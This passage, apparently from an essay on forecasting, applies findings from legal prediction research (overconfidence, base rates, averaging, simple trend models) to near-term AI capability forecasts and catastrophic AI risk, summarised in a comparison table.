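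Kahneman and Klein also list what such a method needs: the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Near-term AI questions meet some of these requirements. They have clear scores and several years of data, but tests become too easy and the rate of progress can change within a year. A trend is therefore a good starting point and a baseline that forecasters should have to beat, as "always reverse" is for predictions of Supreme Court decisions. Forecasters should still take new information into account.

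An AI catastrophe meets almost none of these conditions. Starting estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 depending on which events are treated as comparable, so forecasters advised to start from the base rate have no single number to use. Base rates may still be useful for parts of the problem, such as how often companies meet their own safety deadlines or how often outsiders steal closely guarded software.

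| Legal finding | Near-term AI capabilities | Catastrophic AI risk | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most confident forecasts are the most overconfident | Likely to apply; check the forecaster's own record | May apply, but gives no usable correction | Some AI forecasters have been well calibrated |
| Experience doesn't improve calibration | Applies mainly to people who get no scores | Applies | Experts may have other useful knowledge |
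| Taking a side biases predictions | Applies, in a direction that depends on the role and the question | Applies, in an unknown direction | People choose their roles in AI, so views may come first |
| Listing weaknesses helps students but not litigators | May help newcomers | Little reason to expect a benefit | Can make a correct extreme forecast worse |
| Averaging improves accuracy | Applies | Reduces random error, but the method and the choice of people decide the answer | Doesn't correct shared errors |
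| Simple models rival experts | Applies to questions with a measurable trend | Doesn't apply | The trend may change |
| Experts neglect base rates | Applies; use trends as a benchmark | Applies only to parts of the problem | People disagree about which cases are comparable |
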